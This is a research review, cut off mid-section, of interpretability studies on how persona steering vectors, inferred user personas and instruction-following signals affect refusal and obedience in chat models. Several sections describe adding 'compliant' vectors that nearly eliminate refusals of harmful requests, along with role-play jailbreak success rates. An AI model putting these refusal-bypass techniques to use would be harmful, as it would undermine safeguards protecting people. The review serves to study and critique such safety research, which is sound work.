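A persona can affect refusal in some models, but the evidence that it generally controls refusal is weak. The main experiment added a "compliant" persona vector to two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both refused far less. However, the researchers built that vector partly from instructions to refuse and added it so late in the network that it could only affect the final steps before the answer. Other experiments changed how the model represented the user, and some may have worked by making harmful requests seem innocent.

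### Steering toward compliance

Zhong and Li studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their persona vector is the difference between the mean activation under eight system prompts that ask for complete, direct answers and the mean under eight that ask for the opposite. Their refusal direction comes from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests. They added the persona vector at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. In some runs they also added the refusal direction, or removed the persona direction, at various layers. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 500 characters contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

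| Edit | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Refusals, Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Same, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Same, with refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
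| Same, with persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Same, with persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate on refusal. In their account, the model's earlier layers still compute that it should refuse, but a compliant persona stops the later layers from expressing the refusal.

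### What the layer results show

A vector added at layer 20 cannot affect earlier layers, except through the words the model then writes. Any suppression of refusal therefore had to happen at layer 20 or later, so finding it there doesn't show where personas normally act.

Removing the persona direction at layer 20 seems to give the strongest result, but this edit comes immediately after the addition. If v is the persona direction, with length 1, and α is the amount added, the two edits together give

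(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·v)v = h − (h·v)v

The α cancels, so this condition is the same as ablating the persona direction in an unsteered model. Refusals return, as expected. Removal at layer 18 fails because the vector has not yet been added.

Ablating this direction at layer 20 didn't make Qwen refuse more. Its refusal rate was 67.1%, against 69.0% with no edit, though it had plenty of room to rise. This suggests that Qwen's own position along the direction doesn't normally hold refusals back. Llama also doesn't seem to need this component to refuse, since its rate barely changed.

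Removing the persona component at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers could have acted on the added vector by then. Llama's refusal rate still returned to 85.9%, so most of the effect depended on the component staying in the residual stream after layer 22. Removing it at layer 24 recovered only about half of the lost refusals, apparently because the rest of the effect had already moved into other directions.

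Zhong and Li's random control is weak because removing one random direction out of thousands changes an activation very little. They did not run a better control, which would add a random vector of the same size as the persona vector. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of control in a different steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, and the random vectors lowered refusal from 98% to 87% on average. General disruption could therefore explain part of the drop in refusal that Zhong and Li found, but probably not a drop all the way to 1.6%.

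The experiments that added refusal back are harder to interpret. With refusal added at layer 14, Llama Guard 3 flagged 98.1% of Llama's responses as unsafe. Yet GPT-4o, which rated how much harmful information the responses contained on a scale from 0 to 3, gave them an average of 0.01. The responses were neither recognisable refusals nor useful answers, so the edit may have damaged the text. Zhong and Li tested coherence on 50 harmless prompts in several conditions, but not in this one.

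Adding refusal at layers 22 and 24 raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.5%, but Llama Guard still flagged 53.7% of all responses. The overlap between the labels implies that at least 29% of responses contained a refusal phrase but were unsafe according to Llama Guard, so some of the recovery was only in the wording. However, neither model refused any of the 50 harmless prompts when refusal was added at late layers. The added direction seems to have worked together with something specific to harmful requests, which supports the idea that the models had still detected the harm. The harmless prompts were very easy, though, such as a question about the capital of France.

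### Responses that were neither refusals nor harmful

The persona vector removed refusals much more reliably than it produced harmful help. Zhong and Li classified 42.2% of Llama's steered responses as bypasses, meaning harmful answers, and 56.2% as "degenerate", meaning neither a recognised refusal nor harmful according to the judges. Some of the degenerate responses may have been nonsense, but others may have been safe answers or refusals in unusual words. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's responses received this label, and steered models stayed coherent on all 50 harmless prompts.

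GPT-4o's average score for harmful information in Llama's responses rose from 0.05 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means generic background and 2 means at least one useful detail. The increase was modest compared with the near-disappearance of refusals.

Despite these objections, the results support a narrower claim. Adding a compliance vector late in the network can suppress refusal, and in Llama most of the vector's effect is still mediated by its own direction two layers later. Zhong and Li state the conclusion more cautiously in their conference abstract than in the paper, writing that "personas can condition refusal", but even that wording assumes that the vector represents a persona.

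### A persona or just compliance?

The prompts used to make the vector make this assumption doubtful. The eight negative prompts tell the model to withhold information, treat questions as dangerous, deflect or refuse. The vector therefore points partly from instructed refusal to instructed compliance, so adding it should reduce refusals. Zhong and Li also made vectors for eight other traits, including evil, nurturing and arrogant, but tested them only for effects on hostility, emotional attunement and coherence. Their claim about refusal therefore depends on the one trait whose opposite is refusal.

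Steering may lower refusal without changing the model's persona. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that compliance vectors learned from harmless data lowered refusal of harmful requests in every model tested. Vectors for answering in JSON, which has little to do with persona, also lowered it, though by less.

The persona and refusal directions are nevertheless far from opposite, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen at layer 20. This may be because they come from different contrasts. The refusal direction is based on harmful versus harmless requests, so it may largely track harm, while the persona vector is based on instructions to answer versus instructions to withhold. Joad and colleagues found a similarly low cosine between directions for refusing harmful and harmless requests, so Zhong and Li's two directions could both concern refusal without being alike.

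Because the cosines are small, Zhong and Li argue that the persona vector does not simply cancel the refusal signal. But cancellation depends on the vector's length as well as its angle. Adding a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the refusal component by 1.8, which is 90% of a component of 2 but only 9% of a component of 20.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the role of this overlap more directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination. Under a simple jailbreak, the cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected harmful answers in five of the six models, but 2% in the 3-billion-parameter model.

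The researchers then removed the refusal component from each vector before steering with it. In the five larger models, this reduced the average effect on harmful answers by about 15 to 25%. Direct overlap predicts the effect well but accounts for less than half of it. The rest may come from other refusal directions, or later layers may recreate the refusal component after the edit. So Zhong and Li are probably right that cancellation is not the whole explanation, although this doesn't follow from the cosines.

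A steering vector's intended effect may also be separable from its effect on refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) learns which part of a steering vector weakens safety, in order to remove that part and keep the rest. If this works for persona vectors, the part that suppresses refusal may have little to do with the character.

The compliant persona is also not a departure from the default assistant. Zhong and Li built their own version of the Assistant Axis and found that its cosines with the persona vector were +0.10 in Llama and +0.13 in Qwen. The axis's cosines with the refusal direction were −0.12 and −0.06. Suppressing refusal with the persona vector is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model drifts from its default character. The weak link between the axis and refusal fits Lu and colleagues' finding that steering toward the assistant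 mostly produced harmless answers instead of refusals.

### The persona the model attributes to the user

A model can also represent what kind of person is asking. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested in *Who's asking?* whether this representation affects refusal in Llama 2 13B Chat. They wrote roughly 100 statements for each of ten user personas, such as altruistic, selfish and unlawful, and for a control persona who prefers coffee to tea. They either put the statements in the prompt or turned them into yes-or-no questions and built steering vectors from the answers. They tested the model on 100 harmful requests that had been reworded to be less blatant, which made about ten of them inoffensive.

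Without any edit, the model answered 39% of the requests. The table gives some of the results with each edit, in percent.

| Subject of the statements | Statements in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 25 | 32 | 42 |
| Selfish user | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Unlawful user | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Altruistic user | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Curious user | 46 | 39 | 34 |
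| User who prefers coffee | 42 | 45 | 40 |

Subtracting the selfish vector raised the answer rate the most. Having the user claim good qualities in the prompt raised it much less, perhaps because the model treats users who praise themselves as less trustworthy. The persona vectors mainly changed answers to harmful requests, while the prompts also increased refusals of harmless ones.

Most of the smaller differences are weak evidence, because the sampling error with 100 requests is about five percentage points. Even the coffee vector raised the answer rate by six points. The 14-point increase from subtracting the selfish vector is more convincing, but it is the largest increase among many edits, and the researchers chose the steering layer by its success rate.

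Ghandeharioun and colleagues first concluded that changing the user persona was more effective than controlling refusal directly, but the published version of their paper limits the comparison to "certain more direct attempts". Their refusal vector was weak and raised the answer rate by only three points. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 models, ablating a better refusal direction had a far larger effect.

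The selfish and refusal vectors had a cosine of 0.88 at the steering layer, and the average cosine with refusal across all personas was 0.59. Part of this similarity comes from the answer format, which weakens it as evidence of a shared mechanism. All the vectors come from questions with yes-or-no answers, and the researchers found that vectors associated with "Yes" resembled one another whatever their subject.

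### Which beliefs about the user matter?

A later paper, *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (ICML 2026), divides user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. It finds that models represent them in coherent subspaces of a few dimensions each, rather than along one generic user direction. Positions along directions in these subspaces predict whether a model will refuse a given prompt, and moving activations along them changes the user profile the model infers. But a change in the inferred profile doesn't show that refusal changes too, so these results are stronger evidence that models represent user personas than that those representations cause refusals.

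Holmov and colleagues measured refusal itself. For each of many conversations, they asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and intent. They then trained a system to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model had to give the same answers using only those numbers, without seeing the conversation. The numbers therefore summarize the model's beliefs about the user, and editing them is a way to change those beliefs.

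A prompt's position along the intent direction, from adversarial to benign, predicted refusal with 88% accuracy on 390 prompts. This could reflect how harmful the prompts were, because a harmful request is evidence of bad intent. The training data make intent and harmfulness even harder to separate, since most of the variation in intent came from a large set of adversarial prompts.

In the causal test, shifting the inferred intent toward benign lowered refusal on StrongREJECT from 98% to 62%. Random vectors and a vector for the user's gender each lowered it to 87%, so about 11 of the 36 points could be a general effect of disturbing the activations. The remaining 25 points are still a substantial effect of intent, but the test used only one model and three random vectors.

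"Intent" may be too specific a name for what changed. The directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and interaction style had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so the model may have one general representation of how hostile or friendly an exchange is. Steering one attribute also changed 37% of the model's answers about other attributes. The model's representations of the user persona and of the request's perceived harm may also partly overlap.

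### Changing the interpretation or blocking the expression

A persona could reduce refusals by changing how the model interprets a request. For example, if the model infers that the user is a novelist, it may rate a question about poison as less dangerous. Alternatively, the model could detect the danger as usual, but the persona could stop it from refusing. Only in the first case would the persona change the harm signal that normally leads to refusal.

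Ghandeharioun and colleagues found some evidence that the selfish vector changes how the model interprets requests. They used Patchscopes, a technique that copies an activation into another prompt so that the model can describe it in words. When they subtracted the vector, the model gave innocent explanations of harmful requests, such as describing a request for misinformation as a "fictional study" meant to encourage critical thinking. It was also more likely to call the user's motives "good" than when they added the vector.

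This doesn't prove that the charitable interpretation caused the model to answer. Subtracting the selfish vector from an activation could make any description of the user kinder, whether or not refusal depends on that description. To test this, researchers could subtract the vector while holding the model's harmfulness signal at its original value. If refusals returned, the vector's effect on refusal would depend on the charitable interpretation.

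*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) offers clearer evidence that judging harm and complying are separable. In reasoning models, it finds a cosine of about 0.1 between the directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness. Steering along either direction could produce refusals. But when the models were asked whether a harmful request could cause harm, reducing perceived harmfulness made them call it safe, while reducing compliance made them answer "I cannot assist". The difference between these answers is clearer than in Zhao and colleagues' similar test, where "No" was ambiguous.

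Zhong and Li's vector is more likely to act on expression, but their design favoured that result. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content had no clear effect on the refusal signal at layer 16. By layer 20, it was probably too late to change refusal by changing how the model interpreted the request. Ghandeharioun and colleagues steered much earlier, at layer 13 of 40. The two experiments may have found different routes partly because they intervened at different depths.

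The persona could also change how the model values a harm it has correctly recognised. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers as the default assistant. The probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones under the assistant, but harmful tasks 1.15 points higher under an evil persona. A probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the same text did not show this reversal. An evil character presumably understands that a request is harmful, and may favour it for that reason.

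Role-play prompts test blocked expression more naturally, because the model must stay in character while it writes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied them in models that don't rely on attention, including state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text. A role-play prompt added a persona component that partly opposed refusal (cosine −0.30). Strengthening refusal alone could make the model begin a refusal, but the persona then pulled the continuation back toward a harmful answer. Attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when the researchers only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when they did both.

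This suggests that a persona can interfere with a refusal that has already started, but the result may not carry over to transformers. In the transformers tested, the persona component pointed in the same general direction as refusal. Zhong and Li's compliance vector had the opposite sign, which is another reason to doubt that "compliant" represents personas in general.

### Larger models and reasoning models

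*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on larger models. The researchers used a system prompt or steering vectors to give models each of 25 personas, based on combinations of five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. They then tested the models on about 380 harmful prompts. The table gives the average percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

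| Model | Persona in the system prompt | Persona by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 3.5 |

Steering had the larger effect in only one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of the two models Zhong and Li used. This suggests that Zhong and Li's result may depend on the model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.5-9B is about as large as Llama. The steering may also have been weaker in practice for the other three, because the researchers used the same nominal strength for all four models and matched it to the effect of prompting only in Llama. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models were, if anything, more sensitive to a steering vector's overlap with refusal.

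A persona in the system prompt seems to affect safety in a similar way across these four models, even though the effect of a persona vector varies widely. The ranking of personas by unsafe answers was similar in all four, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Personas low in conscientiousness were among the riskiest.

Steering a model toward a persona may not produce the same internal state as prompting it to adopt that persona. In Llama, a conscientious and agreeable persona produced unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when prompted and 81.8% when steered, even after the researchers matched how strongly the persona showed on harmless prompts. At the layers most relevant to safety, activations from two ways of prompting a persona had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, while activations from prompting and steering had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20. The conscientiousness vector pointed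 away from refusal more than any other trait vector did, which may explain why steering toward this persona made Llama less safe.

That is a serious problem for the claim that persona controls refusal, because Zhong and Li also steered with a vector rather than assigning the persona in words. A better test would use a system prompt that makes the model refuse less, then remove the persona direction in late layers. If refusals returned, the direction must play a part in how an ordinary persona works.

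Reasoning does not reliably remove these effects. With personas in the system prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave unsafe answers 21.5% of the time and QwQ-32B 23.3%. With steering, QwQ's rate was 9.3% and varied little between personas, while DeepSeek's ranged from 5.6% to 60.0% and was again highest for the conscientious and agreeable persona. DeepSeek's rate with a neutral persona was 28.8%, so some personas made it safer. These are rates of unsafe answers, not refusals, and the researchers did not test whether the personas acted through the prompt, the chain of thought or the final answer.

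## Is there a general internal signal for following instructions?

If chat models had one internal signal for following instructions, refusals, personas and format rules could all depend on it. Researchers have found directions that predict whether a model will follow an instruction and vectors that make it more likely to do so, but there is little evidence that either works across different kinds of instruction. The main probing studies for and against a general signal also have design problems that limit the conclusions they support. Experiments on individual components suggest that models process different instructions in similar stages but with partly different components.

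### Predicting whether a model will obey

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will follow an instruction. They used five types of instruction that a program can check: include certain words, avoid certain words, repeat a word a minimum number of times, add placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. They combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers.

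The models answered every prompt, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether each answer would follow the instruction, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They tested the probe on new tasks with types of instruction it had trained on. In a separate test, they trained it on four types and tested it on the fifth. The scores below are AUROCs, which give the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

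| Model | New tasks | New types of instruction | Knowing only the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The probes worked fairly well on new tasks but barely beat chance on new types of instruction. Heo and colleagues conclude that models may represent whether they will follow an instruction before they start to answer, but that no single direction represents this for every type of instruction.

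The last column suggests a simpler explanation. Success depended heavily on the type of instruction. Llama-2-7B repeated a word often enough 86% of the time but avoided forbidden words only 19% of the time. A classifier that ranked prompts only by the average success rate of their type would have scored 0.81. Heo and colleagues do not report this baseline, but it follows from their success rates if one probe covered all five types, as the design implies. Their probes scored slightly below the baseline in every model, and the two columns rank the models in the same order. The probes may therefore have detected only the type of instruction, not whether the model would obey it. That would also explain why they failed on new types.

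Training and testing a probe within a single instruction type would settle the question, because the type would then be the same for every example. Adding more types did not help. With 23 types in eight categories, the average score on an unseen category was between 0.44 and 0.57 for the same token and layers. Individual scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but the extremes are unreliable because some categories had very few successes. For example, Mistral's 0.94 was for a punctuation rule that it followed only 6% of the time.

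Heo and colleagues also steered the models with the direction. The share of instructions followed rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral, while random directions lowered it by 2 to 8 points, so the direction has some effect. But the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each type of instruction and used the same prompts to find and test the direction. They report similar but slightly worse results on held-out prompts.

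It is also unclear what the direction represents. The researchers changed 20 prompts for the two Llama models by rewording them, making the instruction easier, or choosing a more familiar task. Rewording shifted the activations along the direction more than the other changes did. That is odd for a signal of obedience, since an easier instruction, such as a shorter list of forbidden words, should make success more likely.

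### A separate vector for each instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* that steering can make models follow particular instructions. They studied Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. To compute a vector for JSON, for example, they averaged the activations at the last token of prompts such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with a demand for JSON, then subtracted the average for the same prompts without it.

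If u is that direction, with length 1, steering replaces each activation h with

h + (z − h·u)u

where z is the average position along u when the prompt contains the instruction. If z is 8 and an activation is at 3, steering adds 5. Every activation therefore ends up where it would typically be if the user had asked for JSON.

When the prompt did not mention the format, steering raised the share of answers in the right format from about 10% to about 30%. The initial 10% met the requirement by accident, for example because a short sentence had no commas. When the prompt did contain the instruction, the models already followed it 60 to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped two of the four. As the researchers increased the strength of a vector for brevity, Phi-3's film plot shrank from 324 words to 23.

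Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each instruction, though their results are sometimes cited as support for a general instruction-following dimension. They did not test whether the JSON vector would also help a model write in lowercase. If the vectors had a large common part that meant "follow the instruction", steering with one instruction's vector should still help the model follow a different instruction in the prompt.

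The results on forbidden words suggest that the vectors mostly carry the content of an instruction. The researchers first made vectors from prompts that told the model to avoid a word, but these vectors raised the probability of that word. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked much better. The vector for ending with a given phrase was also ineffective, probably because the phrase varied and averaging over many phrases removed the content. A general signal to obey would be of little use without the instruction's content.

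Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 toward two instructions at once, such as writing in lowercase and leaving out a particular word, by adding the two vectors at different layers. This is consistent with the instructions having largely separate representations, though it does not rule out a shared component.

### Nine tasks and a general probe

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue against a universal mechanism. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on nine tasks, some about form (such as word counts and JSON) and others about content or style (such as topic, sentiment and formality). They trained specialist probes on each task, and general probes on all nine together, to distinguish responses that satisfied the instruction from those that did not.

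The table gives accuracy averaged over all probe types, layers and token groups. The average specialist row is the mean of the nine specialist figures.

| Probe | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Word exclusion | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JSON | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Word count | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Formality | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
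| Word inclusion | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Average specialist | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

On these averages, the general probe beats the topic specialist in all three models, the sentiment specialist in Llama and the toxicity specialist in Qwen, so Rocchetti and Ferrara's statement that general probes consistently do worse than specialists is not quite true. This is weak evidence for a general signal, though, because those tasks are harder and the general probe's average also includes easy ones. The average specialist is a fairer comparison, and the general probe trails it by 4 to 8 points.

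Neither result is strong evidence for or against a shared signal. A linear probe on thousands of dimensions could do well without one by combining nine unrelated cues. It could also do worse than the specialist probes just because it has to fit more varied data.

Transfer is a better test, because a specialist probe is not trained on the other tasks. Transfer was mostly weak, with some exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Rocchetti and Ferrara take this as a sign that small groups of tasks share intermediate skills. This explanation fits the results better than a universal signal, which should transfer to most tasks.

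They then removed the information that one task's probe used and checked whether another task's probe still worked. To do this, they trained a linear classifier, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated the process until accuracy fell below 0.55. They measured the damage to the other probe as

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

so a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 counts as a loss of one half. Most removals did little. The exceptions often ran only one way: in Llama, the topic probe depended on information about sentiment and word exclusion. Removing what the general probe used barely affected most specialists, which is the study's best evidence against a universal signal.

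Rocchetti and Ferrara call this causal ablation, but the edit only tests whether two probes use the same information. The model never generates a new answer after the edit, so the experiment does not show what the model needs to follow instructions. The best probes for different tasks also came from different layers. A direction may represent something else at another layer, so removing it there could have little effect even if the tasks shared a mechanism. Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge this problem but argue that the main directions are fairly stable.

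Whether there is a general signal may depend on the model. Llama, the largest of the three, had the best general probe and the clearest difference between prompts with constraints and open-ended text. But the open-ended text also lacked the chat template, which could have caused much of that difference. Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute Llama's results to better-organised skills and do not think larger models develop a more unified signal.

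### Who wrote the responses?

Rocchetti and Ferrara also report that models monitor constraints while they write but do little advance planning. Their probes were near chance before the response began, then rose sharply in accuracy once it started and peaked at the token that ends the response. This seems to contradict Heo and colleagues, whose probes predicted success from the end of the prompt.

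According to the appendix, Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of texts from four language models and existing datasets, then ran each prompt and response through the model under study in a single pass. The models under study therefore did not write the labelled responses during the experiment. To make failures, the researchers paired a prompt with a correct response to a different version of the task. For example, a 20-word sentence that satisfied one prompt became a failure for a prompt that asked for five words.

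A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt cannot depend on the text that follows. The same prompt could come before a success or a failure, and the two were equally common. A probe that uses only the prompt activations therefore cannot predict the outcome better than chance, even if the model has planned its own answer in detail. The lack of evidence for planning follows from the study's design and does not contradict Heo and colleagues.

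The probes detect whether a supplied text matches a request, which is closer to checking someone else's work than to following an instruction. A model could use one mechanism to notice a mismatch and another to produce a matching answer. Every average in the table is also lower because it includes tokens before the response, where accuracy could not exceed chance.

Some probes may also have used superficial cues. Those for character counts exceeded 0.9 accuracy within the first layers. To detect compliance that early, the model would already have had to measure the text and compare it with the request. The probes more likely detected some other difference between the texts chosen as successes and failures.

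A better test of planning would combine the two designs by having the model write its own answers, as in Heo and colleagues' experiment, and applying the probe to one type of instruction at a time. Sampling several answers to the same prompt would also show how much of the outcome is still undecided when the model starts to write.

### Shared stages, different components

Models do at least represent an instruction before they answer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) showed this in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave an instruction, such as to state whether an animal can fly or to state its typical colour, and then the query. The researchers copied the activation at the instruction's last token into a prompt that contained only a filler token and the animal's name, which made the correct answer more likely.

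Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that the models had summarised the instruction before they read the query. Copying the summary from two layers together often worked much better than the effects of copying from each layer separately would predict, so an edit at a single layer could make an instruction's representation look unimportant. The summary selected different pathways in later layers for different tasks. Pretrained models built similar summaries, but these selected pathways only after instruction tuning. The tasks had very short answers, so the experiment does not show how a model keeps to a rule over several paragraphs.

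Sun and colleagues studied longer answers, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B. They chose six instructions, including to avoid commas, add a title and write entirely in capitals. For each instruction, they replaced the weights of one component at a time in the pretrained model with those from its instruction-tuned version, and measured how far this moved the activations toward a direction for that instruction.

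The mechanisms for the six instructions had a similar layout. Neurons in early layers supplied information about the instruction, attention heads in middle layers collected and routed it, and later neurons turned it into output. But the most important heads and neurons had limited overlap across instructions. When the researchers restored the 2,000 early neurons most important for one instruction, that instruction usually recovered the most, while the others recovered partly.

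This causal evidence supports partial sharing, with a common sequence of stages and some common neurons. However, Sun and colleagues excluded any of their benchmark's 25 instructions whose directions were too weak to use, and instructions without a clear direction may work differently. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) similarly finds some neurons that respond to many types of instruction and others that are specific to types such as code or summarisation. The general neurons may only process the language that instructions have in common.

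### Do failures occur together?

If a general signal for following instructions sometimes weakened, a model should break several rules in the same answer. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 70B to commercial models such as GPT-5.5, with up to 12 constraints at a time. Programs checked compliance with all 36 types of constraint.

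For each pair of constraints, Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures. The average was only 0.067, and 54% of pairs were between −0.05 and 0.05. The little correlation there was seemed to come from features that several constraints share. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count. The low correlation is evidence against a signal that switches obedience on or off for a whole answer.

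The pooled success rates do not show the same independence. With eight constraints, models satisfied 41% of individual constraints and all eight 5.7% of the time. If each constraint independently had a 41% chance of being satisfied, models would satisfy all eight less than 0.1% of the time. Pooling strong models with weak ones can produce this gap, so the correlations within each model are more informative. But Vasileva took the median across models, which could hide a few models whose failures cluster.

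*ComplexIF* (2026) finds that models that satisfy one constraint in a task are slightly more likely to satisfy the others. Its 14 models satisfied two constraints together at a rate 3 points higher than expected if the constraints were independent, and three constraints at a rate 6 points higher. The paper attributes this to some tasks making every constraint harder. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) finds strong correlations between some pairs of constraints, but the clearest example is a pair with nearly the same meaning, a clear purpose and unambiguous language.

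Independent failures rule out only a signal that varies from answer to answer. A general tendency to obey that stayed constant within each model would not affect these correlations, so one has to compare models to detect it.

### When earlier answers break the instruction

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) provides such a comparison. A user tells the model to answer every question in a certain way, such as always replying "USA". The conversation then contains 1 to 50 earlier answers, attributed to the model, that do something else, such as replying "EU". The researchers measured how often the model followed the instruction on the next question. Here the pressure to break the instruction comes from the pattern of earlier answers rather than from a conflicting instruction, as it does when a user contradicts the system prompt.

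The study covers 13 models and 16 instructions. The main test uses 13 of the instructions, five of which require a fixed phrase. The other eight require varied answers: translations, code in a given programming language, a formal or casual persona, or a statement that the model likes or dislikes being helpful. The table gives average compliance in percent.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Varied answers |
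|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 57 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

Models that comply more with one group of instructions also tend to comply more with the other. The correlation between the columns is 0.68, and it stays the same without the two Llama models. With only 13 models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The second column also combines personas with translation, code and preferences, so we can't tell from it whether models that keep to a persona also keep to a fixed phrase.

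Changes to a single model also raised compliance in both groups. When Hermes-4 70B reasoned before answering, its compliance rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on varied answers. Training OLMo 3.1 32B on preferences between answers raised its compliance from 4% to 11% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 22% on varied answers.

These results could reflect a general tendency to obey, but they could also reflect how readily each model copies its earlier answers, because every condition applies the same kind of pressure. Follow-up tests on three models support a role for copying. When told to label each question as science or humanities, the models stopped following the instruction about as easily as they did with fixed phrases, even though labeling required them to understand the question. When they had to write varied facts about a set topic and could ignore the question, they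 resisted the pressure at least as well as in the original varied tasks. Repeated short answers are easy to copy, and Camassa and Shiller suggest that induction heads may override the instruction.

One of Hermes's chains of thought fits that explanation. It identified the model's earlier answers as wrong and concluded that the reply should be "USA", but the model then replied "EU". The model had represented the instruction correctly, but something closer to the output determined its answer.

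Models' own predictions do not reliably show whether they will follow an instruction. Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict their next answer in the tests with fixed phrases. Llama 3.3 70B predicted it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 93% of the time. The predictions were 83.5% accurate overall, mostly because models that nearly always copied the pattern predicted that they would.

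Compliance also depended on what the instruction said. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to repeat phrases that matched its training, such as "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6% of instructions to repeat their opposites. In the second case, the earlier answers contained the phrase that training favours, so the pattern and the training both worked against the instruction. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was only one percentage point. A general signal may contribute to obedience in both models, but in Opus something specific to the content can outweigh it.

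## What decides whether the system prompt is obeyed?

When a system prompt and a user's message conflict, the instruction hierarchy requires the model to follow the system prompt. In tests with format and style rules, some models nearly always do and others almost never do. The outcome seems to depend mostly on what the two instructions require and how strongly the text of each influences the answer. There is little evidence of a general signal for the system prompt's authority. Refusal matters when a rule concerns whether to answer at all, but probably not for most other rules a developer might set.

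### Eight models and 41 conflicts

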